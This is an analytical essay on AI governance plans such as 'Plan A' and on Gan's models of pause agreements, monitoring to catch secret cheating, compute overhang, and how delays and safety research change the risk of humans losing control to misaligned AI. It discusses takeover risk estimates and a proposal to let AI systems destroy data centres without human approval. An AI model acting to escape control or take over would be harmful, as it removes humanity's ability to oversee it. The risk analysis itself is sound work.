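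The authors' estimates of the chance of takeover differ greatly under the less cautious plans. For Plan C, Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent, while Thomas Larsen, the lead author, and Kokotajlo put it at about 70 percent. For Plan D, the estimates range from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Kokotajlo).

Greenblatt (2025) also labeled an earlier set of plans by letter. Plan A provided ten years for safety work, Plan B one to three years, and Plan C only the two to nine months by which the leading company was ahead. He put the risk of takeover at 7 percent for Plan A and 75 percent for Plan E, in which almost nobody works on safety.

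### How the time to respond shrinks

Even if both countries want to pause, each might gain by restarting research in secret. The other then has to find out and restart its own before it falls behind. Gan measures the time this response takes by how long the rival would need to catch up with the paused leader.

The visible gap stays the same throughout a mutual pause, but both countries' compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. If the rival started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it started after a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The catch-up time falls more slowly than compute grows because the rival catches up partly by copying the leader's work, which Gan assumes doesn't speed up with compute.

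An agreement therefore needs more monitoring the longer it lasts. In Gan's model, a country that cheats gets its best outcome if nobody notices in time. If inspectors do notice, the other country restarts and both end up in a race. Monitoring must be good enough that this gamble is no better than keeping to the deal, but neither country will pay more for it than it gains from cooperating instead of racing. Together, the two conditions give the shortest response time at which an agreement can work:

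w = [η / (C − R)] · ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

C is the value of cooperating, R the value of an open race, T the value of cheating successfully, and η the cost of monitoring per expected detection a month. Gan sets C at 2.5, R at 1, T at 3.2 and η at 27, which makes w 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Response time | Longest acceptable average time to detect cheating | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1) |
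|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

In this example, cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, when the response time has dropped to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but by then both countries would rather race than pay for them.

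In Gan's game, the least monitoring that deters the rival from cheating has only a 32 percent chance of catching an attempt in time. A government might not accept the remaining 68 percent chance that an attempt succeeds. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

The month 18.9 limit on cooperation depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be supportable until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Either a two-month delay in restarting research or compute that doubled every three months instead of six would lower the limit to month 10.9. The length of takeoff hardly matters, since the limit is month 19.1 with a 36-month takeoff.

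Both countries can also extend the agreement by promising to do the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors check it. In the physical model, this lowers the risk remaining after a three-year pause by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the risk of cooperating in the game, which falls from 10 to 6.8 percent. This makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. The countries can then manage with a response time of 5.4 months, and the last date moves to month 25.5.

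### What Gan assumes about the countries' motives

No evidence supports the values that Gan assigns to survival and strategic control, or his cost of monitoring. He also holds the leader's chance to cheat constant, so in the main example the rival always has 12 months to respond to a secret American advance. If that time also shrank, and a cheating leader needed only as much progress as it makes in the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, the agreement would last until month 12.4.

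Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Since a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still finish takeoff first, the rival would gain from cheating only if it could do something decisive while temporarily ahead.

The assumed danger of racing affects when cooperation is possible and how long it lasts. Gan's main example uses a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but his takeoff model gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development instead carries a 25 percent risk, cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts about three days.

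### Agreements between near equals

The leader has less time to respond if its rival resembles it. A rival that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader and didn't need to copy the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

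Two equally capable countries have no gap to close, so whichever cheats is ahead at once. How long an agreement lasts then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. In Gan's example, no agreement works if the cheater gains a decisive lead after making as much progress as the first six months of takeoff bring at full speed. If the cheater needs 12 months' worth of progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it needs the whole takeoff period's worth, until month 22.8.

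Plan A would deliberately move China closer to this position. Developers would publish their algorithms, and by 2040 China would have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and the United States 35 percent. But Plan A would also slow compute growth, which would let an agreement last longer. If compute grew by about 60 percent a year, in the middle of the range planned from 2034, the agreement in Gan's main example could last about 65 months under his equations. An agreement between equals that would otherwise end at month 12.4 would last about 45 months. Plan A's pause at the top-expert level is supposed to last 60 months.

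These figures are rough because Gan's countries pause at the Automated Coder, which is much less capable than the AIs of 2035 under Plan A. Expert-level AIs might help inspectors find secret projects, but they could also help a government hide one.

### Stored compute and faster takeoff

If an agreement collapses, both countries will have far more compute than they had when it began. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this could make takeoff much faster than it would have been without a deal. He estimates that compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project expects each tenfold increase to make takeoff about five times as fast. At that rate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could be over in two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) or in less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

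The size of this effect depends on the research elasticity. Davidson's figures imply a value of about 0.7. With Gan's value of 0.5, takeoff would be 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040. With the value of 0.22 implied by the researchers interviewed for AI 2027, it would be only about 3 and 8 times as fast. Davidson adds that under Plan A, companies may discover algorithms that governments then judge too dangerous to use, and a country that left the deal could use these stored algorithms all at once.

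Gan's mutual pauses also end in a faster takeoff, but he estimates that longer ones leave much less risk, because developers have learned more about safety by then. This doesn't settle the objection, because his equation treats each gain in capability as equally dangerous whether it takes a month or an hour, so it can't represent people losing control because events move too fast for them to react. His estimate of 1.5 percent risk after a four-year pause is therefore hard to trust, since the whole takeoff then lasts less than two months.

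Davidson thinks the harm from stored compute depends on what would have happened without a deal. If AI would almost certainly have caused human extinction anyway, a faster takeoff could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was only 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff, a failed agreement could make one possible and raise that risk.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

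The AI Futures Project proposes destroying the new compute if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo wants to return the world roughly to where it was before the agreement. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country.

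Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes compute destruction as a version of this. Under Plan A, however, the countries would agree in advance to make their data centres vulnerable.

For the threat to work, a country would have to detect cheating and destroy the data centres very quickly. Gan's inspectors have months, but Davidson says even a few days' delay could be fatal if takeoff can finish within days. The cheating country could copy its new model and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips or prepared troops to defend the sites.

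Davidson worries most that the other country would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from striking. Here, the same fear would keep a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy its data centres in return. The punishing country would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate, because its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth once only the pre-deal stores were left.

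Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. People would also have to trust AI with this power before they had solved alignment.

Gan also suggests banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through software. This would leave much less compute for a takeoff if the deal failed. It would also stop the response time from shrinking, which happens in his model only because compute grows. If compute didn't grow at all, the rival would need about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted.

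The drawback is that software can leak to secret projects. Larger models may also be easier to align than more efficient ones, for instance because they can reason in readable text. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but would start with software, because a government can add chips later much more easily than it can persuade people to destroy them.

### Halting for longer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international agreement that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. Its main reason is the risk that misaligned AI would permanently disempower or kill humanity, and it considers a halt the only acceptable response. Plan A would instead continue development to the level of top human experts within about six years, relying on guarded data centres and constant monitoring to control systems that might not be aligned.

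*AI 2040* calls its version of this idea Plan S. Countries ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, while companies keep serving customers with existing models. The ban makes AI progress at least ten times slower. *AI 2040* says Plan S might be better than Plan A. It is simpler, so inexpert regulators would have fewer chances to get it wrong, and it doesn't require anyone to manage a rapid build-up of compute and expert-level AI.

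They still prefer Plan A because they expect even a well-run halt to collapse within about a decade. During the halt, alignment researchers would have only weaker AI to study and to help them, so the race would resume with less progress on safety. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard, or that expert-level AI is already too dangerous to contain, has reason to give this argument less weight, because a failed attempt to control more capable AI could be irreversible.

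### Whether countries would agree

The AI Futures Project's own estimates are a reason to doubt that any such deal will happen or last. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project gives Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. 80,000 Hours reports a slightly higher estimate from the project, 5 to 20 percent, for Plan A "or something like it".

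*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related criticism that Plan A explains in detail how countries would monitor compute and threaten to destroy it, but contains no real procedure for making decisions together. The countries would need one from the first year of research under the deal, because they would have to agree repeatedly on how capable AI may become and which algorithms are too dangerous to use.

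A deal could also take away the United States' advantage. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up in both compute and algorithms, so it would be much more likely to win if the agreement failed and nobody destroyed the data centres. Davidson fears that this could end with a single global dictator, but he still thinks Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Alexander points out that the risk from dangers AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also adds up during a delay.

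An agreement may still be worth seeking, because China could have its own reasons to accept. It is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and its government may also fear social upheaval and loss of control. Verification may be cheap compared with the data centres. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Gan's monitoring cost isn't in dollars, so we can't tell from these figures whether his condition would hold.

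Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. In Senate testimony on September 30, 2026, he suggested cutting the share of compute that leading developers use for AI research from about half to around 10 percent. In Gan's baseline, that cut would delay top-expert-dominating AI by about 10 months, whether or not China joined.

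## When extra months lower the risk of losing control

A ten-month delay makes AI safer only if researchers use the time to learn something that protects people from later models, and that protection outweighs the danger of living with the current model for longer.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

Gan measures danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI if they haven't already lost it. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives the total danger, H, and the probability of losing control is 1 − e^(−H). In the baseline, the risk at full speed is 75 percent, which corresponds to an H of 1.386.

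The hazard follows the same equation as in the discussion of risk ceilings:

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The state hazard, h, builds up with time, because every month in use gives a model new chances to act against its developers' intentions. The step hazard, k, builds up with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. Gan takes the distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

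If researchers learn nothing, S stays at zero and the total danger is

H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where both integrals run from F = 0 to F = 1, and t′(F) is the number of months the developer spends per unit of capability. A slower developer spends more months at each level, so the first integral grows. The second doesn't contain time at all. At full speed, each integral contributes half of the 1.386. If the developer moved at half speed at every level, the state hazard would double, the step hazard would stay the same, and the risk would rise from 75 to 87.5 percent.

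So in this model, a slowdown can lower the risk only if researchers add to S or the developer ends up spending less time with the most dangerous models.

### The value of one more month

Suppose a developer pauses for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done, one month late. Gan calculates what the month is worth from three quantities:

- m, the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month
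- A, the total danger still ahead on the developer's path
- w, the danger per month of waiting with the current model

New knowledge of m removes about a fraction m of all the danger still ahead, so it saves m · A. While the developer waits, it takes no steps, so the only cost is the state hazard of the model it already has. The net value is

value of a month = m · A − w

At the Automated Coder milestone, with the usual share of compute for safety research, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002. The extra month is worth 0.117 and lowers the risk of losing control from 75 to about 72 percent. The table applies his formulas to later dates.

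| Month of takeoff | Capability | Danger still ahead | Saved by a month of learning | Danger of waiting a month | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | +0.117 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | +0.088 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | +0.039 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to keep in use, and the developer has already taken many of the steps that new knowledge could have made safer. How much researchers learn during the pause changes this date only slightly. It is month 16.7 if the compute from capability research goes to safety, and month 14.8 if all compute serves customers.

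### Risk after a year of delay

The next table gives the remaining risk when a single developer uses 12 months of lead in different ways. Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent in every column, so columns with less productive safety research also have less dangerous models.

| Policy | Baseline productivity | Half | A quarter | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors (7.7% research, 25% safety) | 16% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
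| 12-month pause with safety | 20% | 40% | 54% | 70% |
| 12-month all-inference pause | 63% | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| Models at least 21 months old for AI research | 68% | 81% | 87% | 92% |

The two pauses take the same number of months, but in the baseline the all-inference pause removes only 12 points of risk, while the other removes 55. Most of the benefit comes from what researchers do during the delay. An all-inference pause is a poor use of a year's lead, though it may still be worth having as a stopgap.

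The rule on older models does badly because it adds most of its time late in takeoff, when waiting is dangerous. A ceiling on monthly risk has the same problem. With it, the risk of losing control is 65 percent in the baseline and 82 percent if safety research is half as productive, which is worse than full speed. The developer stays under the monthly limit, but for so long that the total risk grows.

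If the models instead stay as dangerous as in the baseline, the ceiling lowers the risk from 94 to 88 percent. In both cases, the developer takes far longer than its one-year lead.

### If safety research achieves nothing

The right-hand column of the table shows the extreme case of no learning, which isolates the effect of time. Compute floors then raise the risk by 5.4 points, from 75 percent to 80, because the developer has the same steps to take but spends longer at every capability level.

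A 12-month pause at the Automated Coder lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even though researchers learn nothing from it. The reason is compute overhang: the developer waits with a model that is not very dangerous, then spends less time than usual with the more dangerous ones. The change in total danger is

12 × 0.00235 − 0.201 = −0.173

where 0.00235 is the monthly danger of waiting and 0.201 is the state hazard that the developer avoids by hurrying afterwards.

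This gain comes entirely from going faster later, so it is strange to call it a benefit of slowing down. If the developer instead resumed its original schedule a year late, it would lose that gain, and the pause would raise the risk by about 0.7 points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 also raises the risk, because waiting adds more risk than the later speed-up removes. If the pause begins at month 15, the risk rises by 7.7 points.

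The result also depends on the assumption in Gan's equation that a step is equally dangerous whether the developer takes it in a week or a year. But people who have less time to test each model might well miss more, so doubling the speed would more than double the monthly danger from new steps. If it quadrupled that danger, and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, the early pause would raise the risk to about 78 percent by the same formulas. The pause stops helping once the monthly danger from new steps grows faster than roughly the 1.65th power of speed. Nobody knows the true exponent, so this small gain is weak evidence for pausing.

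The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) studies technology in general and finds that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high. An earlier version (2024) explains that faster progress shortens the time spent at each technology level and makes societies richer sooner, and richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note an exception, quoted in the essay *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth makes the transition riskier if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Even then, they find that stopping permanently isn't the safest choice as long as standing still carries any danger.

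The argument about growth is strongest against slowing everything, including safety research. A pause could instead stop AI development while safety research continues. Whether that helps depends on how much researchers learn during the pause, which can't be determined from the argument about growth.

### Early or late

In the baseline, the best time for a year of safety research is at the start, because the knowledge gained then protects against every later model and waiting does little harm. But this relies on two convenient assumptions, that researchers learn no faster with better models and that everything they learn about an early model stays useful for a much stronger one.

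Gan relaxes both in a comparison of four cases. In each, the developer takes a 12-month pause with safety, then resumes its original schedule a year late.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that stays useful across takeoff | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts at the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
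| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both assumptions fail, and then by about three points. Even then, the best time to pause is at a capability of 0.18, well within the lower half of the range. Losing half of the knowledge does far more harm than choosing the wrong month. A 36-month takeoff makes the case for waiting somewhat stronger, moving the best month in the last row to 26.1 and raising the gain from waiting to about six points.

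The AI Futures Project, by contrast, prefers to add time late in takeoff. Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and recommends a pause once AGI exists but before developers deploy it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" then because researchers can study the real system instead of only its predecessors. They can probe it under controlled conditions, modify it and use its abilities to speed up their own work.

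In his model, safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months after AGI arrives and remains fast for about another year. It then slows to roughly its pre-AGI rate for several years, as researchers run out of tractable problems, and eventually becomes very slow. The best pause in many of his scenarios is therefore short, from a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that if people pause too early and decide it was pointless, they may refuse to pause when it matters.

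Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how the paused AI is used. In Gan's model, it stays in use, so a late pause means months of exposure to a dangerous system. In Bostrom's, developers hold the new system back while they study it, and the main harms of waiting are ordinary deaths and the benefits people go without. A developer that could lock its best AI away would be closer to Bostrom's case. If locking it away removed nine tenths of the state hazard, a month of waiting at month 17 would be worth +0.039 in Gan's formula instead of −0.126.

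The same formula implies that, with the model in use, a month at the halfway point is worth as much as a month at the start only if researchers have become about 1.9 times as productive. If waiting were harmless, 1.3 times would be enough. A 1.9-fold gain isn't much to expect from researchers who have AI assistants near the level of human experts. The case for adding months late is therefore stronger than the four-case table suggests, provided that developers can contain the AI they are studying.

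The effect of a slowdown also depends on what happens after takeoff. Gan stops counting danger once AI reaches the top-expert-dominating level, assuming that such an AI, if people still control it, can help align its successors. Bostrom's pause would begin around this point. In one variant, the final model's state hazard continues after takeoff and fades as researchers learn more. The risk ceiling, which slows a developer late, then lowers the risk by 52 points instead of 10. Late delay also works well if safety research speeds up as total compute grows.

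Across ten versions of the model, each with a full-speed risk of 75 percent and with every policy adjusted to use a year of lead, the effects vary as follows:

| Policy | Smallest benefit or largest harm | Largest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Pause with safety | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |
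| Older models for AI research | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |

The ceiling has both the best and the worst single result. A government that doesn't know how safety research works would take less risk by moving compute into that research early. It could still save some of its lead for a late pause if it expected to be able to contain the model.

### How productive safety research must be

A government might want to promise both that monthly danger will stay under a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as in Gan's fitted baseline, because the safety work alone would then take longer than the 30 months available.

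That is only a minimum, because a developer that always puts all its compute into safety never reaches the final model. Gan therefore tests a schedule in which the developer puts all its compute into safety for a year, then follows its full-speed path a year late. In that second phase, 12.5 percent of compute goes to capability research and the rest to safety research. The developer keeps both promises on this schedule if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether any schedule would work.

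Under this schedule, customers would get no service until month 30 and would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The developer would be left with an 8 percent risk of losing control if productivity were exactly 0.69. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a schedule with a smaller loss for customers would also leave a risk of about 8 percent. The developer would study safety for 7.5 months and keep serving customers afterwards, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of their five-year value.

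The narrow gap between 0.57 and 0.69 depends on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it is lost over takeoff, the learn-first schedule needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity. Capping the hazard also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's limit for all 30 months, the chance of losing control would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The learn-first schedule is much safer only because its hazard stays far below the limit most of the time.

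### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

All these results depend on the two risk figures in the AI Futures Project's example, 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent under risk limits. The project attributed them to imagined outside assessors and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

To fit the productivity of safety research, Gan treated the risk limits as a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder, with compute standing still and the usual share for safety. He then chose the productivity that makes this pause reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The calculation is

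0.018 + 0.356 × 1.386 = 0.511

The first number is the danger during the pause, and the second is the fraction of later danger that remains after a year of learning. A total danger of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

The model can't confirm that a year of pacing cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, because he built that judgment into it. It can show what else would be true if his judgment were right, for instance that a pause with safety would lower the risk much more than an all-inference pause of the same length.

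The results depend heavily on this judgment. If the project had estimated 55 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would give a little over half the productivity. Compute floors and a pause with safety would then each leave a risk of nearly 40 percent, instead of 16 and 20 percent.

Eli Lifland's estimates for the plans in *AI 2040* imply a productivity close to the fitted one. If the half-year that domestic regulation adds to takeoff explained the whole fall in his estimates from 75 to 55 percent, each month would remove about 9 percent of later danger. But Lifland belongs to the same group, so his estimates are hardly independent support, and his regulated plan includes more than extra time.

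Researchers can't measure the effect on a catastrophe that has never happened. But they could test part of the assumption by checking how often an alignment method that works on one model still works on the next, much stronger one. If methods usually stop working on the stronger model, the case for using the lead early is weaker.

### Lower starting risks

Many people think that 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different events and periods, but they give an idea of the range.

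When he reran the model with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, he assumed that pacing removes the same proportion of the danger and lowered the ceiling to match. He kept the productivity bounds at 0.57 and 0.69. The month after which waiting no longer lowers the overall risk doesn't change, because the danger ahead and the danger of waiting shrink in proportion. The table applies the same scaling to two of the policies.

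| Risk at full speed | Pause with safety from month 0, then the original schedule a year late | Compute floors | Compute floors if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 16% | 80% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 29% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The policies remove most of the risk at every starting level, but as the starting risk falls, the reduction shrinks from about 60 percentage points to a little over 4. The year of delay has the same drawbacks in each case. Less disruptive measures also look better by comparison, since Gan found that moving compute from customers to safety lowers a 25 percent risk to 14 percent without any delay.

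At these levels, the dangers that advanced AI could help prevent start to matter. Damon Binder's 2021 model compares the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence with the continuing risk from other threats, such as nuclear war. As Bostrom summarises it, people should wait until the yearly proportional gain in their chance of a safe deployment falls to the level of the yearly background risk. If the deployment risk falls by a tenth each year and other threats carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction a year, they should wait until the deployment risk is about 1 percent.

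Bostrom is less patient because he counts the interests of people alive today, who would lose years of life while they waited. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. Gan's fitted productivity implies that a year of ordinary safety research removes about 64 percent of the danger. With that figure in Bostrom's formula, existing people would do best to wait about three years and four months if the starting risk were 75 percent, and about nine months if it were 5 percent. If research were a quarter as productive and the starting risk were 5 percent, they would do best not to wait.
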